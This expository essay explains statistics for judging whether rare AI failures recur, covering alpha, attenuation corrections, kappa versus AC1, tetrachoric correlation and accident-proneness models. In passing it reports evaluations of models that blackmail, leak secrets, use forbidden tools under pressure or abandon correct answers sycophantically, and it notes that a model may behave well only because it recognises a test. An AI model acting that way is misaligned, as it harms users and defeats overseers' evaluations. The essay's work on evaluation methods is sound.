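When language models fill in questionnaires, the error does not always stay constant. Psychologists often estimate a questionnaire's reliability with *Cronbach's alpha*, which is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's answers with those a model generated for simulated respondents. On one scale, the model's total scores had 0.41 times the variance of the human ones. If the error had stayed constant,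 alpha would have dropped from 0.94 to about 0.85. It stayed near 0.94 because the variances of individual items had shrunk by almost as much.

Alpha can be higher even when the range of answers is restricted. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, the models' answers typically varied only about half as much as people's, yet alpha exceeded the human value in 79% of comparisons. The study's explanation, that less variable answers leave less to disagree about, can't be sufficient, because alpha is a ratio and rises only if the disagreement between items shrinks faster than the differences between respondents. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a way this could happen: a model trained to be agreeable endorses nearly every socially desirable item, which makes the items look more closely related than they are. Alpha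 fails altogether when answers have almost no variance, as with some of the models in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), where the researchers had to switch to a measure of agreement on rank order.

A drop in real variance lowers reliability only if error variance drops by a smaller proportion. For failure counts with a fixed coefficient of variation, real variance shrinks with the square of the base rate, while error variance shrinks only in proportion to the base rate. Reliability therefore falls as systems become safer, but by less than the formula that assumes constant error predicts.

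### Dividing by almost nothing

A tester who knows the reliabilities can recover the true correlation by reversing Spearman's formula, which means dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. When failures are rare, that divisor is small and the tester knows it only roughly.

Suppose a tester runs 50 prompts from the opening example, again with 100 trials each, so that a round has about five failures. In each of two rounds, five prompts fail once each. The tester estimates reliability as the correlation between the rounds, which depends only on how many prompts fail in both. The tester then compares this model version with the next one on the same prompts and observes a correlation of 0.11. If both versions have the same reliability, the corrected correlation is as follows.

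| Failing prompts in common between the two rounds | Estimated reliability | Corrected correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | Meaningless |
| One | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The true reliability is 0.17, which would give a corrected correlation of 0.67. Whether the tester reports that the two versions have the same weak prompts, or only loosely related ones, depends on whether one extra prompt happened to fail in both rounds. If the observed correlation between versions had been 0.33 and the estimated reliability 0.11, the corrected correlation would have been 3, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. Roughly a third of the time, two rounds like these will give a negative estimate of reliability.

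Using 5,000 prompts instead of 50 would reduce the chance error in each correlation to about a tenth of its size, which would make the correction usable. But it would also require half a million trials per round.

Corrections can be unstable even when reliability is well above zero. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether personality and mood scales correlate more strongly in models' answers than in people's, with a slope of 1 meaning equally strong. Some scales had only two items, and alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.92. When the researchers kept scales with an alpha of at least 0.60, the corrected slopes for larger models ran from 0.78 to 1.05, so the correlations looked roughly as strong as in people. When they raised the cutoff to 0.80, the slopes ran from 1.22 to 1.36, and the correlations seemed stronger in the models.

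### The reliability paradox

Low reliability can also arise when an effect is very dependable. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. A large project repeated this experiment in many laboratories, and the effect appeared every time. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) asked whether the task can also rank people by how much the word slows them down. They tested groups of students twice, three weeks apart, on the Stroop task and six other well-known tasks.

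The reliability of the Stroop slowdown was 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. For the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting symbols, it was 0.40 and 0.57. In the Navon task, people tend to notice a large letter before the small letters that form it. That effect was about the same size in both sessions, but its reliability was zero. The students were able to answer consistently, since their scores on an impulsiveness questionnaire had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91.

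Hedge and colleagues explain that experimenters choose tasks that affect everyone alike, because variation between people obscures the average effect, whereas testers who want to rank people need that variation. In the first group, the flanker slowdown had a smaller measurement error than plain reaction times with no conflicting arrows (15 milliseconds against 24), but it was also less reliable (0.40 against 0.74). If we ignore general shifts between the sessions, these figures imply that the standard deviation between people was only about 12 milliseconds for the slowdown, compared with about 40 for plain reaction times.

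AI developers are in the same position as the experimenter. They want every prompt and every version to be equally safe, and the closer they come to that, the less reliably any test can rank the prompts or versions. In the opening example, 100 trials per prompt give each failure rate a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is precise, but the propensities themselves have a standard deviation of only 0.14 points. If the propensities were all a hundred times as high, the typical standard error would be 2.6 points and the reliability would be 0.97.

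Correcting for attenuation would have changed Hedge and colleagues' conclusions about self-control. They correlated six measures from four tasks that supposedly reflect it, and three of the 15 pairs had statistically significant correlations. After correction, 11 would have passed the same threshold, and the strongest correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90. Hedge and colleagues rightly present this as an illustration rather than a test. The correction divides by a small number, which enlarges the uncertainty along with the correlation, so the old threshold no longer applies.

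#### Later clarifications

Krajcsi shows that an effect's robustness and its reliability don't determine each other, although some researchers took the paradox to mean that robust effects must have low reliability. Reliability depends on the ratio of real variance to error variance, while the power to detect an average effect depends on their sum. An error variance of 30 gives a reliability of 0.14 if the real variance is 5, and 0.87 if it is 200. If both variances are tiny, the average effect will be easy to detect whichever is larger. Krajcsi therefore distinguishes *absolute reliability*, the amount of error in the original units, from *relative reliability*, the share of variance that is real. Both are worth reporting for failure rates, because a system can be safe and precisely measured while its relative reliability is close to zero.

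Others concluded that unreliable measures are harmless as long as one compares groups instead of individuals. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, quote six papers that make this mistake or come close to it. They trace it to a confusion between two kinds of group effect. A change within one group, such as the Stroop slowdown, is easier to detect when people are alike. A difference between two groups is itself a difference between people, so noise hides it in the same way as it hides individual differences. If the tester knows for certain which group each unit belongs to, then

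observed standardised difference = true standardised difference × √reliability

where "standardised" means that we divide the gap between the group averages by the standard deviation within groups.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails more often on prompts in one language than in another, and the true standardised difference is 0.5. At a reliability of 0.17, the measured difference shrinks to 0.2. The tester then needs about 750 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it, by the usual sample-size formula, compared with about 125 if measurement were perfect. These figures assume bell-shaped scores, so they are only a rough guide for sparse counts. But the plain difference between the two average failure rates doesn't shrink. Karvelis and Diaconescu point out that random error leaves it unbiased, which is a good reason to report it in percentage points.

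### Safety scores near the top of the scale

These problems are now common in AI evaluations. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters judged simulated consultations on 14 graded items and seven yes-or-no safety items. The intraclass correlation between raters was 0.40 to 0.58 on the graded items but only 0.02 to 0.33 on the safety items, several of which nearly every consultation passed. Pairs of raters agreed on whether the follow-up advice was appropriate in 83% to 100% of consultations, yet the intraclass correlation for that item was only 0.33. Kappa and phi, two common agreement statistics, have the same weakness.

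This doesn't prove that the raters were good at spotting unsafe advice, since raters who always tick "yes" would agree perfectly. The study would have needed more flawed consultations to tell attentive raters from inattentive ones.

Floor and ceiling effects can also make two measures seem to disagree. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on different datasets and tracked during training how often it gave unsafe answers and how often it refused harmful requests. One rate should fall as the other rises. The rates followed this pattern closely when the training data produced enough variation, but not when both were near their limits. The paper attributes the mismatch to floor and ceiling effects and reports the range of each rate beside the correlations.

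Noise does not explain every strange correlation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour of 11 models across separate conversations with matched settings. Measures of implicit bias were almost identical across conversations, and measures of honesty were partly consistent. The correlation for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what others say, was negative. Noise can pull an expected correlation towards zero but cannot reverse its sign, so something must have changed systematically. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that earlier text in a conversation primes the model's behaviour.

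*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 49 models on emotional-support conversations. On the scale for holding back unwanted advice, the leading models averaged 8.28 out of 10, with scores from 7.56 to 9.10. On the safety scale, they averaged 9.60, which leaves very little room for one model to score higher than another. A low correlation on the safety scale would therefore be weak evidence that the models' safety was unstable.

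The same study shows that scores clustered at one end can also inflate a correlation. The automated scores had a *Spearman's rank correlation* of about 0.40 with human participants' self-ratings, many of which were near the top of a five-point scale. But this was calculated with a shortcut formula that assumes no two scores are tied. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.15 after allowing for ties. Part of the gap is normal, since tau is usually about a third lower than Spearman's correlation.

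When failures are rare, nearly every score is tied at zero, and the shortcut formula becomes useless. For example, if two rounds of the same 1,000 prompts each have five failures, and no prompt fails in both, the formula gives a correlation of 0.985. The proper calculation, which correlates the tied ranks directly, gives −0.005.

### How high could the correlation have been?

A low correlation means little until we know how high it could have been, because luck limits every correlation. Researchers in neuroimaging and psychophysics therefore calculate a *noise ceiling*, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach. A perfect predictor has a reliability of 1, so by Spearman's formula the ceiling is the square root of the data's reliability. In the opening example, even the prompts' exact propensities would have an expected correlation of only 0.41 with the observed failure rates. With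 2,000 trials per prompt, the ceiling would rise to 0.89. Ceilings matter for any noisy target. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) notes that studies in its field score models against human judgements of how safe a street looks, but rarely report how reliable those judgements are.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used noise ceilings to study whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They ran nine evaluations on nine models, three of which had two reasoning settings, giving 108 pairings of a model setting with an evaluation. Each evaluation measures a rate under several conditions. In the sycophancy test, for instance, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model to predict its rates, and correlated the predictions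 with the measured rates across conditions.

When models predicted their own rates, the average correlation with their actual rates was 0.04 if they saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 if they saw the exact questions. Even with the exact questions, the median correlation was only 27% of the ceiling, the highest value possible given the noise. Other models' average behaviour, which involves no self-knowledge, predicted a model's rates better, with a correlation of 0.53 and a median of 69% of the ceiling.

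Correcting for the ceiling also reduces the share of behaviour that appears specific to one model. On a test of academic knowledge, other models' results predicted a model's accuracy across subjects with a correlation of 0.83. Squaring this suggests that the models share 69% of the variance and that 31% is specific to each model, but much of that 31% is noise. Blandfort and Pawar divide the correlation by the ceiling before squaring it, and estimate the specific part at only about 4%.

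They calculate a ceiling by simulating 300 pairs of new rounds from the measured rate and number of samples for each condition, averaging the reliability, and taking its square root. They exclude any pairing with fewer than three usable conditions or with a reliability below 0.5, which means that error makes up more than half the variance. This rule depends only on the measured behaviour, so it can't favour one prediction method over another.

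This procedure can overstate reliability when failures are rare. A simulation that starts from observed rates treats a prompt that failed once by bad luck as truly worse than the others. If all the prompts had the same small chance of failing, the real reliability would be zero, but simulated rounds of the original size would correlate at about 0.5. In the opening example, the simulation would give about 0.55 instead of 0.17, and the data would pass the filter.

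Blandfort and Pawar excluded 15 of the 108 pairings for one of two reasons. In six of them, the measured rates did vary, but too unreliably. Five of these six came from a demographic bias test that scores the difference between two rates, each based on 50 samples. This difference can have a standard error of up to 0.10, and the spread across conditions was only 0.11 to 0.19. These correlations could have been calculated but would have been mostly noise.

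In the other nine, the model never failed in any condition:

| Evaluation | Models with no failures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in both reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 nano | 24 |
| Use of forbidden tools under pressure | Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, GPT-5.5 in both settings | 10 |
| Breaking an airline's booking policy | DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning | 7 |

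These correlations are undefined, like the intraclass correlation of a record with no failures, because a list of zeros has no spread and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Recording them as zero would count them as failed predictions, even though there were no differences to predict. Blandfort and Pawar do record a zero in the reverse case, where the rates vary but the model predicts the same rate for every condition. That seems fair, because the rates did differ and the model predicted no difference.

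They write that the conditions in the nine excluded pairings have no ordering to predict. That is true of the measured rates, but the propensities may still differ. The blackmail evaluation had 24 conditions with 20 samples each, so a model with no failures passed 480 trials. Assuming independent trials, the formula from the previous section gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the model's average failure rate across the 24 conditions, and 14% on its rate in any single condition. A model that failed 5% of the time in one condition and never in the others would pass all 480 trials 36% of the time.

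The exclusions are also uneven, since most of the nine are leading models. When Blandfort and Pawar tested whether self-knowledge improves with model size, they had to leave out the agent tests and use only four simpler evaluations. They add that a model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, in which case its clean record would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

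## Which statistics show whether the same failures recur?

Correlating failure rates takes many trials per prompt. A tester who has run each prompt only twice has four counts: the prompts that failed both times, only the first time, only the second time, and neither time. Suppose systems A and B each attempt the same 1,000 prompts twice and fail on ten in each round. A fails on five prompts both times, and B never fails on the same prompt twice.

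| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that failed in both rounds | 5 | 0 |
| Failed in the first round only | 5 | 10 |
| Failed in the second round only | 5 | 10 |
| Failed in neither | 985 | 980 |
| **Raw agreement** | 99% | 98% |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| **Positive agreement** | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| **Phi** | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| **Tetrachoric correlation** | 0.88 | −1 |

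*Raw agreement*, the share of prompts with the same outcome in both rounds, barely separates A from B. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models' mistakes with people's, gives an example with a higher error rate. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated.

*Positive agreement* is the number of prompts that failed in both rounds divided by the average number of failures per round. It leaves out the prompts that passed twice, and is 5/10 for A and 0/10 for B. The same calculation for passes, called *negative agreement*, gives at least 0.99 for both systems.

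*Cohen's kappa*, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that unrelated outcomes would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If each round has a 1% failure rate and the failures are unrelated, the expected agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9802. Kappa is therefore 0.49 (0.0098/0.0198) for A and slightly below zero for B. In AI research, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa to test whether neural networks and people misclassify the same images, and called the result "error consistency". Here the comparison is between two rounds of the same system.

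### The kappa paradox

Many researchers distrust kappa for data like these. In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti pointed out that two raters can agree on nearly every case and still have a low kappa if most cases fall into one category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates this with invented sets of 100 cases. In one set, each rater says "yes" to about half the cases and they agree on 85 cases, which gives a kappa of 0.70. In another, they also agree on 85 cases, but one rater says "yes" to 85 and the other to 90, and kappa is 0.32. In a third, which has the same pattern as system B, each rater says "no" to five cases but never to the same case, so they agree on 90 cases and kappa is −0.05.

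Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher for the same raw agreement when the raters' totals differ. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples with 60% agreement, kappa is 0.17 when the totals match and 0.26 in one case where they don't. This hardly matters for rare failures. If all ten of A's unrepeated failures had occurred in the first round, the failure rates would have been 1.5% in the first round and 0.5% in the second, but kappa would still have been about 0.50.

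The first paradox still influences how AI researchers report agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated extraction of legal reasoning, two annotators gave nearly all items the same rating on some scales, and kappa became unstable. The study favors AC2, a version of the AC1 coefficient for graded scales.

### The case for AC1

AC1, developed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the formula for kappa with a different definition of chance agreement. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some of the cases. Gwet estimates how often guessing occurs as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the raters put in one of the two categories. This estimate is highest when the raters split the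 cases evenly. Because a guess matches the other rating half the time, chance agreement is half the estimate, or 2π(1 − π). For systems A and B, it is 0.0198, compared with 0.9802 for kappa.

AC1 makes sense for checking graders. Suppose two graders look for unsafe actions in transcripts. Each guesses on 10% of the transcripts and is right about the rest, so each is right 95% of the time. If half the transcripts contain an unsafe action, kappa is 0.81. If only 1% do, kappa drops to 0.14, even though the graders are just as accurate and still agree on 90.5% of transcripts. AC1 is 0.81 in the first case and 0.89 in the second, so graders don't score lower for working on a safer system.

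The low kappa still matters because, when unsafe actions are this rare, most of the graders' flags are false alarms. If one grader flags a transcript, the other flags it only 19% of the time. AC1 is a reasonable measure of the graders' overall competence, while kappa reflects how reliable their flags are.

### Why AC1 can't show recurrence

With a 1% failure rate in both rounds, AC1 is 0.98 if no failure recurs and 1 if every failure does. If failures in the two rounds are unrelated, AC1 is also 0.98, and it rises to 0.998 when the failure rate falls to 0.1%. AC1 therefore approaches 1 as failures become rarer, whether or not they recur.

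Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace this to AC1's chance term, 2π(1 − π). This is the probability that two independent raters who both say "yes" at rate π will disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. In their example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases and disagree as often as those totals allow, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

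They also object to judging AC1 on a popular scale for kappa, on which anything above 0.8 counts as "almost perfect". By that standard, system B's failures would be almost perfectly consistent, although none of them recurs. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another alternative, the B-statistic, but it has the same weakness, with values of 0.99 for system A and 0.98 for system B.

Gwet's model of guessing doesn't fit repeated trials of an AI system either, because a failed trial is a real failure rather than a grader's wrong guess about what a transcript contains. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, objects that kappa's expected agreement is meaningful only if the two ratings are independent. That objection is fair for two graders reading the same transcript. But a tester who asks whether failures recur wants to know whether the two rounds are independent,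 so kappa is right to compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected under independence.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, and Zec and colleagues treat the low kappa as a result of the paradox. But one evaluator used the label "community" four times, another six times and the third never. The reported AC1 fits these counts only if 84% is the share of trials on which all three agreed. In that case, the two evaluators who used the label gave it to the same trial only once, so they agreed that such trials were rare but hardly agreed on which ones they were.

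Defenders of AC1 reply that reliability describes the raters, not how much the cases vary. Klaus Krippendorff, who invented a coefficient similar to kappa, had argued that reliability can be estimated only from data that vary enough. *Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016) responds that nearly every rater gets an easy task right, so the resulting agreement is genuine. It also cites an experiment and a simulation in which AC1's chance term rose with the difficulty of the task, as guessing should, while the chance term of Krippendorff's coefficient fell.

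This is a good argument for using AC1 when graders' cases are mostly easy. Raw agreement is useful for estimating how often two runs of a prompt will end the same way. But an engineer with ten failed prompts wants to know whether those prompts will fail again, and the 980 prompts that passed twice are almost irrelevant to that question. Positive agreement and the recurrence rate measure this directly, and kappa shows how far recurrence exceeds what randomly scattered failures would produce.

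### Phi and unequal failure rates

*Phi* is the ordinary correlation between the two rounds, with failures scored as 1 and passes as 0. It equals kappa when both rounds have the same failure rate. When the rates differ, phi can't reach 1, because some prompts must fail in one round and pass in the other.

Suppose a system fails on ten of 1,000 prompts in the first round and 50 in the second, and the 50 include all of the original ten. No stronger overlap is possible with these totals. If p₁ is the lower failure rate and p₂ the higher one, the maximum is

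maximum phi = √[p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))]

For 1% and 5%, this is √(0.0095/0.0495), or 0.44. A tester who expected a value near 1 would see a weak correlation, even though every failure recurred.

Kappa has a similar upper limit, 0.32 in this example. Klein, Meven and colleagues found in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) that researchers had often compared models and people with very different accuracies, so kappa was bound to be low. They advise reading kappa alongside the accuracies. For repeated trials, it helps to report recurrence in both directions. In this example, 100% of the first round's failures recur in the second round, but only 20% of the second round's failures had occurred in the first. This difference, which a single coefficient hides, suggests that the old faults remained while new ones appeared.

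### The tetrachoric correlation

Karl Pearson's *tetrachoric correlation*, introduced in 1900, avoids this limit. It assumes that every trial has a hidden score, such as how close the system came to failing, and that a failure occurs when the score passes a threshold. It also assumes that the scores from the two rounds together follow a two-dimensional normal distribution (a bell curve in each round). With a 1% failure rate, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two rounds' hidden scores that would produce the observed number of double failures. For system A, it is 0.88.

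Each round can have its own threshold, so the coefficient can still reach 1 when failure rates differ between rounds. It also measures the link between rounds separately from the base rate. If the hidden correlation stayed at 0.88 while the failure rate dropped from 1% to 0.1%, kappa would fall from 0.49 to 0.39.

But the four counts can't test the normality assumption. For a given number of prompts, only three counts are free to vary, and the model has three adjustable quantities (two thresholds and a correlation), so it can fit almost any record exactly. Suppose 20 of A's prompts fail half the time and the other 980 never fail. On average, five prompts would fail twice, five only in the first round and five only in the second, which is A's record. The model would still estimate a correlation of 0.88, even though the bell-shaped scale it assumes would not exist. The assumption matters most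 when failures are rare, because the estimate then depends on the shape of the distribution's extreme tail.

An empty cell can also make the estimated correlation depend heavily on how the tester handles the zero. No prompt failed twice in system B's record, so the best-fitting correlation is −1, which would mean that failing once protects a prompt from failing again. A common repair is to replace the zero with one half. If the totals stay the same, this raises the estimate to 0.28.

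### From recurrence to correlation

The recurrence rate, kappa and the intraclass correlation ρ are closely linked. Suppose the two trials of a prompt are interchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference, so both rounds have the same base rate μ. Let R be the recurrence rate. A first trial fails with probability μ, and if it does, the second fails with probability R, so both fail with probability μR. If the trials were unrelated, that probability would be μ². The difference, μR − μ², is the covariance of the two scores. Each score has a variance of μ(1 − μ), and dividing the covariance by this variance gives

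ρ = (R − μ) / (1 − μ)

Kappa has the same formula. The two trials disagree with probability 2μ(1 − R), and unrelated trials would disagree with probability 2μ(1 − μ). Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of these two probabilities, which simplifies to (R − μ)/(1 − μ). For system A, kappa is (0.50 − 0.01)/0.99, or 0.49.

When the observed rates differ slightly between rounds, ρ is exactly equivalent to a version of kappa that uses their average. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* identifies this version as an older coefficient, Scott's pi. The choice between Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa rarely matters. In the example with rates of 1% and 5%, Scott's pi is 0.31 and Cohen's kappa is 0.32.

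Klein and colleagues offer another way to interpret kappa when the rates match. Suppose the second round copies the first round's outcome on some prompts and draws a fresh outcome, at the same base rate, on the others. Kappa is then the probability of copying. A first-round failure recurs if the second round copies it or if a fresh draw fails, so R = kappa + (1 − kappa)μ, which is the formula above rearranged. However, kappa doesn't show that any outcomes are actually copied, because the 20 prompts that fail half the time produce the same kappa without any fixed outcomes.

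Since ρ can be close to zero even when some prompts are much riskier than others, the ratio R/μ is also worth reporting. It equals 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of the failure propensities. In the opening example of the previous section, the base rate is 0.1% and the recurrence rate is 0.3%. A prompt that has failed once is therefore three times as likely to fail again as an average prompt is to fail, but ρ is only 0.002.

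Two trials per prompt would almost never reveal that threefold difference. With 1,000 prompts, the expected number that fail twice is 0.003, so a tester would have to repeat the exercise more than 300 times to expect one. Two trials can reveal concentrated faults like A's, but detecting diffuse differences takes more trials per prompt and statistical models that use all of them.

### How much ten failures can show

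Five of the ten prompts that failed in A's first round failed again, so the estimated recurrence rate is 50%. The exact 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%. There would be a 2.5% chance of five or more repeats out of ten if the true rate were at the lower limit, and the same chance of five or fewer if it were at the upper limit. If the base rate is 1%, these limits correspond to ρ values of 0.18 and 0.81.

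This interval is wide, but all of it is far above the base rate. If A's failures had fallen on prompts at random, we would have expected 0.1 repeats, and the chance of five or more would have been less than one in 100 million. B's record is less conclusive. Random failures would give no repeats 90% of the time, so it fits scattered failures well. But the exact interval for zero out of ten reaches 31%, so this result would not be very surprising even if a quarter of B's failures tended to recur.

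If the rounds are interchangeable, the tester can take A's 15 prompts that failed at least once, of which five failed twice. The exact interval for this share runs from 12% to 62%. If the share is q, the recurrence rate is 2q/(1 + q), so the interval for the recurrence rate is 21% to 76%. Counting A's repeats in both directions, as ten out of 20, would give an interval of 27% to 73%, which is too narrow because each of the five repeating prompts counts twice. To narrow the interval to roughly 40% to 60%, a tester would need about 100 first-round failures, half of which recur. At a base rate of 1%, that takes 10,000 prompts in the first round, although only the 100 failed prompts need a second trial.

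Klein and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty of kappa by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the recorded prompts and recalculating kappa each time. They warn that this biases kappa downwards when errors are very rare or very common. If one round of 1,000 prompts has only two failures, about 13% of the new samples will contain neither, and kappa will be zero in those samples if the other round still has a failure.

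The same thing happens when a real round has no failures.

| | Ten failures, then none | None in either round |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99% | 100% |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Positive agreement | 0 | Undefined |
| Kappa | 0 | Undefined |
| Phi and tetrachoric correlation | Undefined | Undefined |
| Recurrence from first round to second | 0 of 10 | Undefined |

Raw agreement and AC1 each have the same value, to two digits, when ten failures in the first round are followed by none in the second as they do for system A, where half of the failures recurred. Both statistics reach their maximum when neither round has any failures.

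*A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) reports how pairs of clinicians assessed patients for 12 personality disorders. In one group of ten patients, one clinician diagnosed dependent personality disorder in a single patient and the other in none, so kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. In ten of the 48 comparisons, neither clinician found a case, and the published table lists kappa as 1.00, although the formula gives zero divided by zero. If AI testers followed that convention, every pair of rounds without failures would be scored as perfectly consistent.

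Undefined values also cause problems when a tester tracks several kinds of failure and some never occur, because the average kappa is then undefined too. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, describe the standard solution of averaining the observed and expected agreements first and then calculating a single kappa. Suppose one kind of failure has A's record and 19 others never occur. The pooled kappa is still 0.49, because the kinds that never occur add nothing to the numerator or the denominator. Averaging AC1 over the 20 kinds would instead give a value above 0.999.

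## How can lasting differences be told from chance?

The statistical models that can detect weak differences between prompts come from studies of factory accidents a century ago. Statisticians asked how chance alone would distribute accidents among workers, most of whom had none.

### Accident-prone workers

Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, analysed minor accidents among women making artillery shells. They wanted to know whether the few women who had several accidents were more liable to them than others or just unlucky. If every woman has the same small chance of an accident at every moment, the number of accidents per woman follows a *Poisson distribution*, which depends only on the average. One group of 647 women (the paper's heading has 648, but its counts add up to 647) averaged 0.47 accidents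 each over five weeks.

| Accidents | Women observed | Expected from luck alone | Expected if liabilities differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 or more | 5 | 1 | 7 |

More women had no accidents, and more had three or more, than luck alone would produce. The counts are *overdispersed*, meaning they vary more than they would if every woman had the same probability of an accident. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but here the mean is 0.47 and the variance is 0.69.

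Greenwood and Yule's explanation, which produced the last column, gives each woman her own constant accident rate. The rates follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that starts at zero. They chose this curve for convenience and admitted that no evidence favoured it over other skewed curves. Fitting it takes only the mean and variance of the counts. Chance alone would give a variance equal to the mean, so the remaining 0.23 is the estimated variance of the underlying rates. Their standard deviation is therefore about 0.47, the same size as the mean. In *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness* (1952), Bates and Neyman described it as customary to assume that each person's count follows a Poisson distribution, with a rate that varies between people.

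Later writers often remember this research for a simpler finding. *Measuring Failures Proneness* (2021), for example, reports that a small percentage of workers in a British factory were involved in most of the accidents. That is weak evidence of proneness, because when the average is well below one accident per person, most people have none and a minority must have all of them. In the shell group, the 68 women with two or more accidents were 11% of the workers and had 56% of the accidents. By luck alone, about 8% of the women would have had two or more accidents, and they would have had 37% of the total.

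The model also predicts that a woman who had s accidents in the first period should average (0.96 + s)/3.06 in the next five weeks. The 68 women who had 56% of the accidents in the first period would have only about 25% in the second, and nearly half would happen to women who had none in the first. Dismissing all 68 would therefore prevent only about a quarter of future accidents, even though real differences exist between the women. Cameron's *Accident proneness* similarly reports that reviewers of the field had agreed for some 20 years that accident-prone people contribute little to the total. If AI failures are spread this widely across prompts, a developer who blocks every prompt that has failed so far should also expect most later failures to remain.

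#### What a second period adds

Better evidence comes from following the same people through two periods. *Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events, Particularly to Industrial Accidents* (Newbold, 1927) reports correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between workers' accident counts in consecutive three-month periods in the munitions factories. In 11 later factory groups, nine correlations were between 0.2 and 0.6, and two were negligible. Some workers may have had more dangerous jobs, but in four groups the people with more accidents at work also tended to have more at home, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.3.

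Newbold compared each observed correlation with the one that constant differences plus chance would produce, and most matched reasonably well. Newbold preferred this to dividing the observed correlation by its expected value, because dividing draws attention to a hypothetical higher figure.

A group's counts can also look like pure luck because the period was short. Of 134 miners, 103 claimed no sickness benefit in a year, 27 claimed once and four claimed twice, almost exactly what a Poisson distribution would give. Newbold was confident that differences would appear over a longer period. If the period becomes k times as long, the spread due to real differences grows by a factor of k, while the spread due to luck grows only by a factor of √k. Newbold therefore advised watching the same people for longer rather than adding more people.

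Bus drivers in the Swedish city of Uppsala show this effect. In *Bus driver accident record; stability over time, exposure and culpability*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2019) found that drivers' accident records had an average correlation of about 0.15 between single years, 0.28 and 0.31 between four-year periods in two samples, and 0.41 between six-year periods in a third. They attribute the low correlations to restricted variance rather than to changes in the drivers.

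The drivers' accident totals can be used to predict the correlation between the two six-year halves. The 133 drivers in the third sample averaged 3.49 accidents over 12 years, with a variance of 8.58. Luck accounts for a part of that variance equal to the mean, 3.49, and real differences account for the remaining 5.09 or so. In a six-year half, luck contributes 1.75 to the variance and real differences contribute a quarter of 5.09, or 1.27. The expected correlation is therefore 1.27/(1.27 + 1.75), or 0.42, close to the observed 0.41. The same calculation for the two four-year comparisons gives 0.38 and 0.33, somewhat above the observed values.

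Some drivers may have had more accidents year after year only because they worked longer hours. When af Wåhlberg and Dorn divided accidents by hours worked, one of the four-year correlations fell from 0.31 to 0.27, although they attribute the drop to a few outliers. Similarly, an AI agent may fail more often on one task only because that task has more steps.

### Twenty failures on 200 prompts

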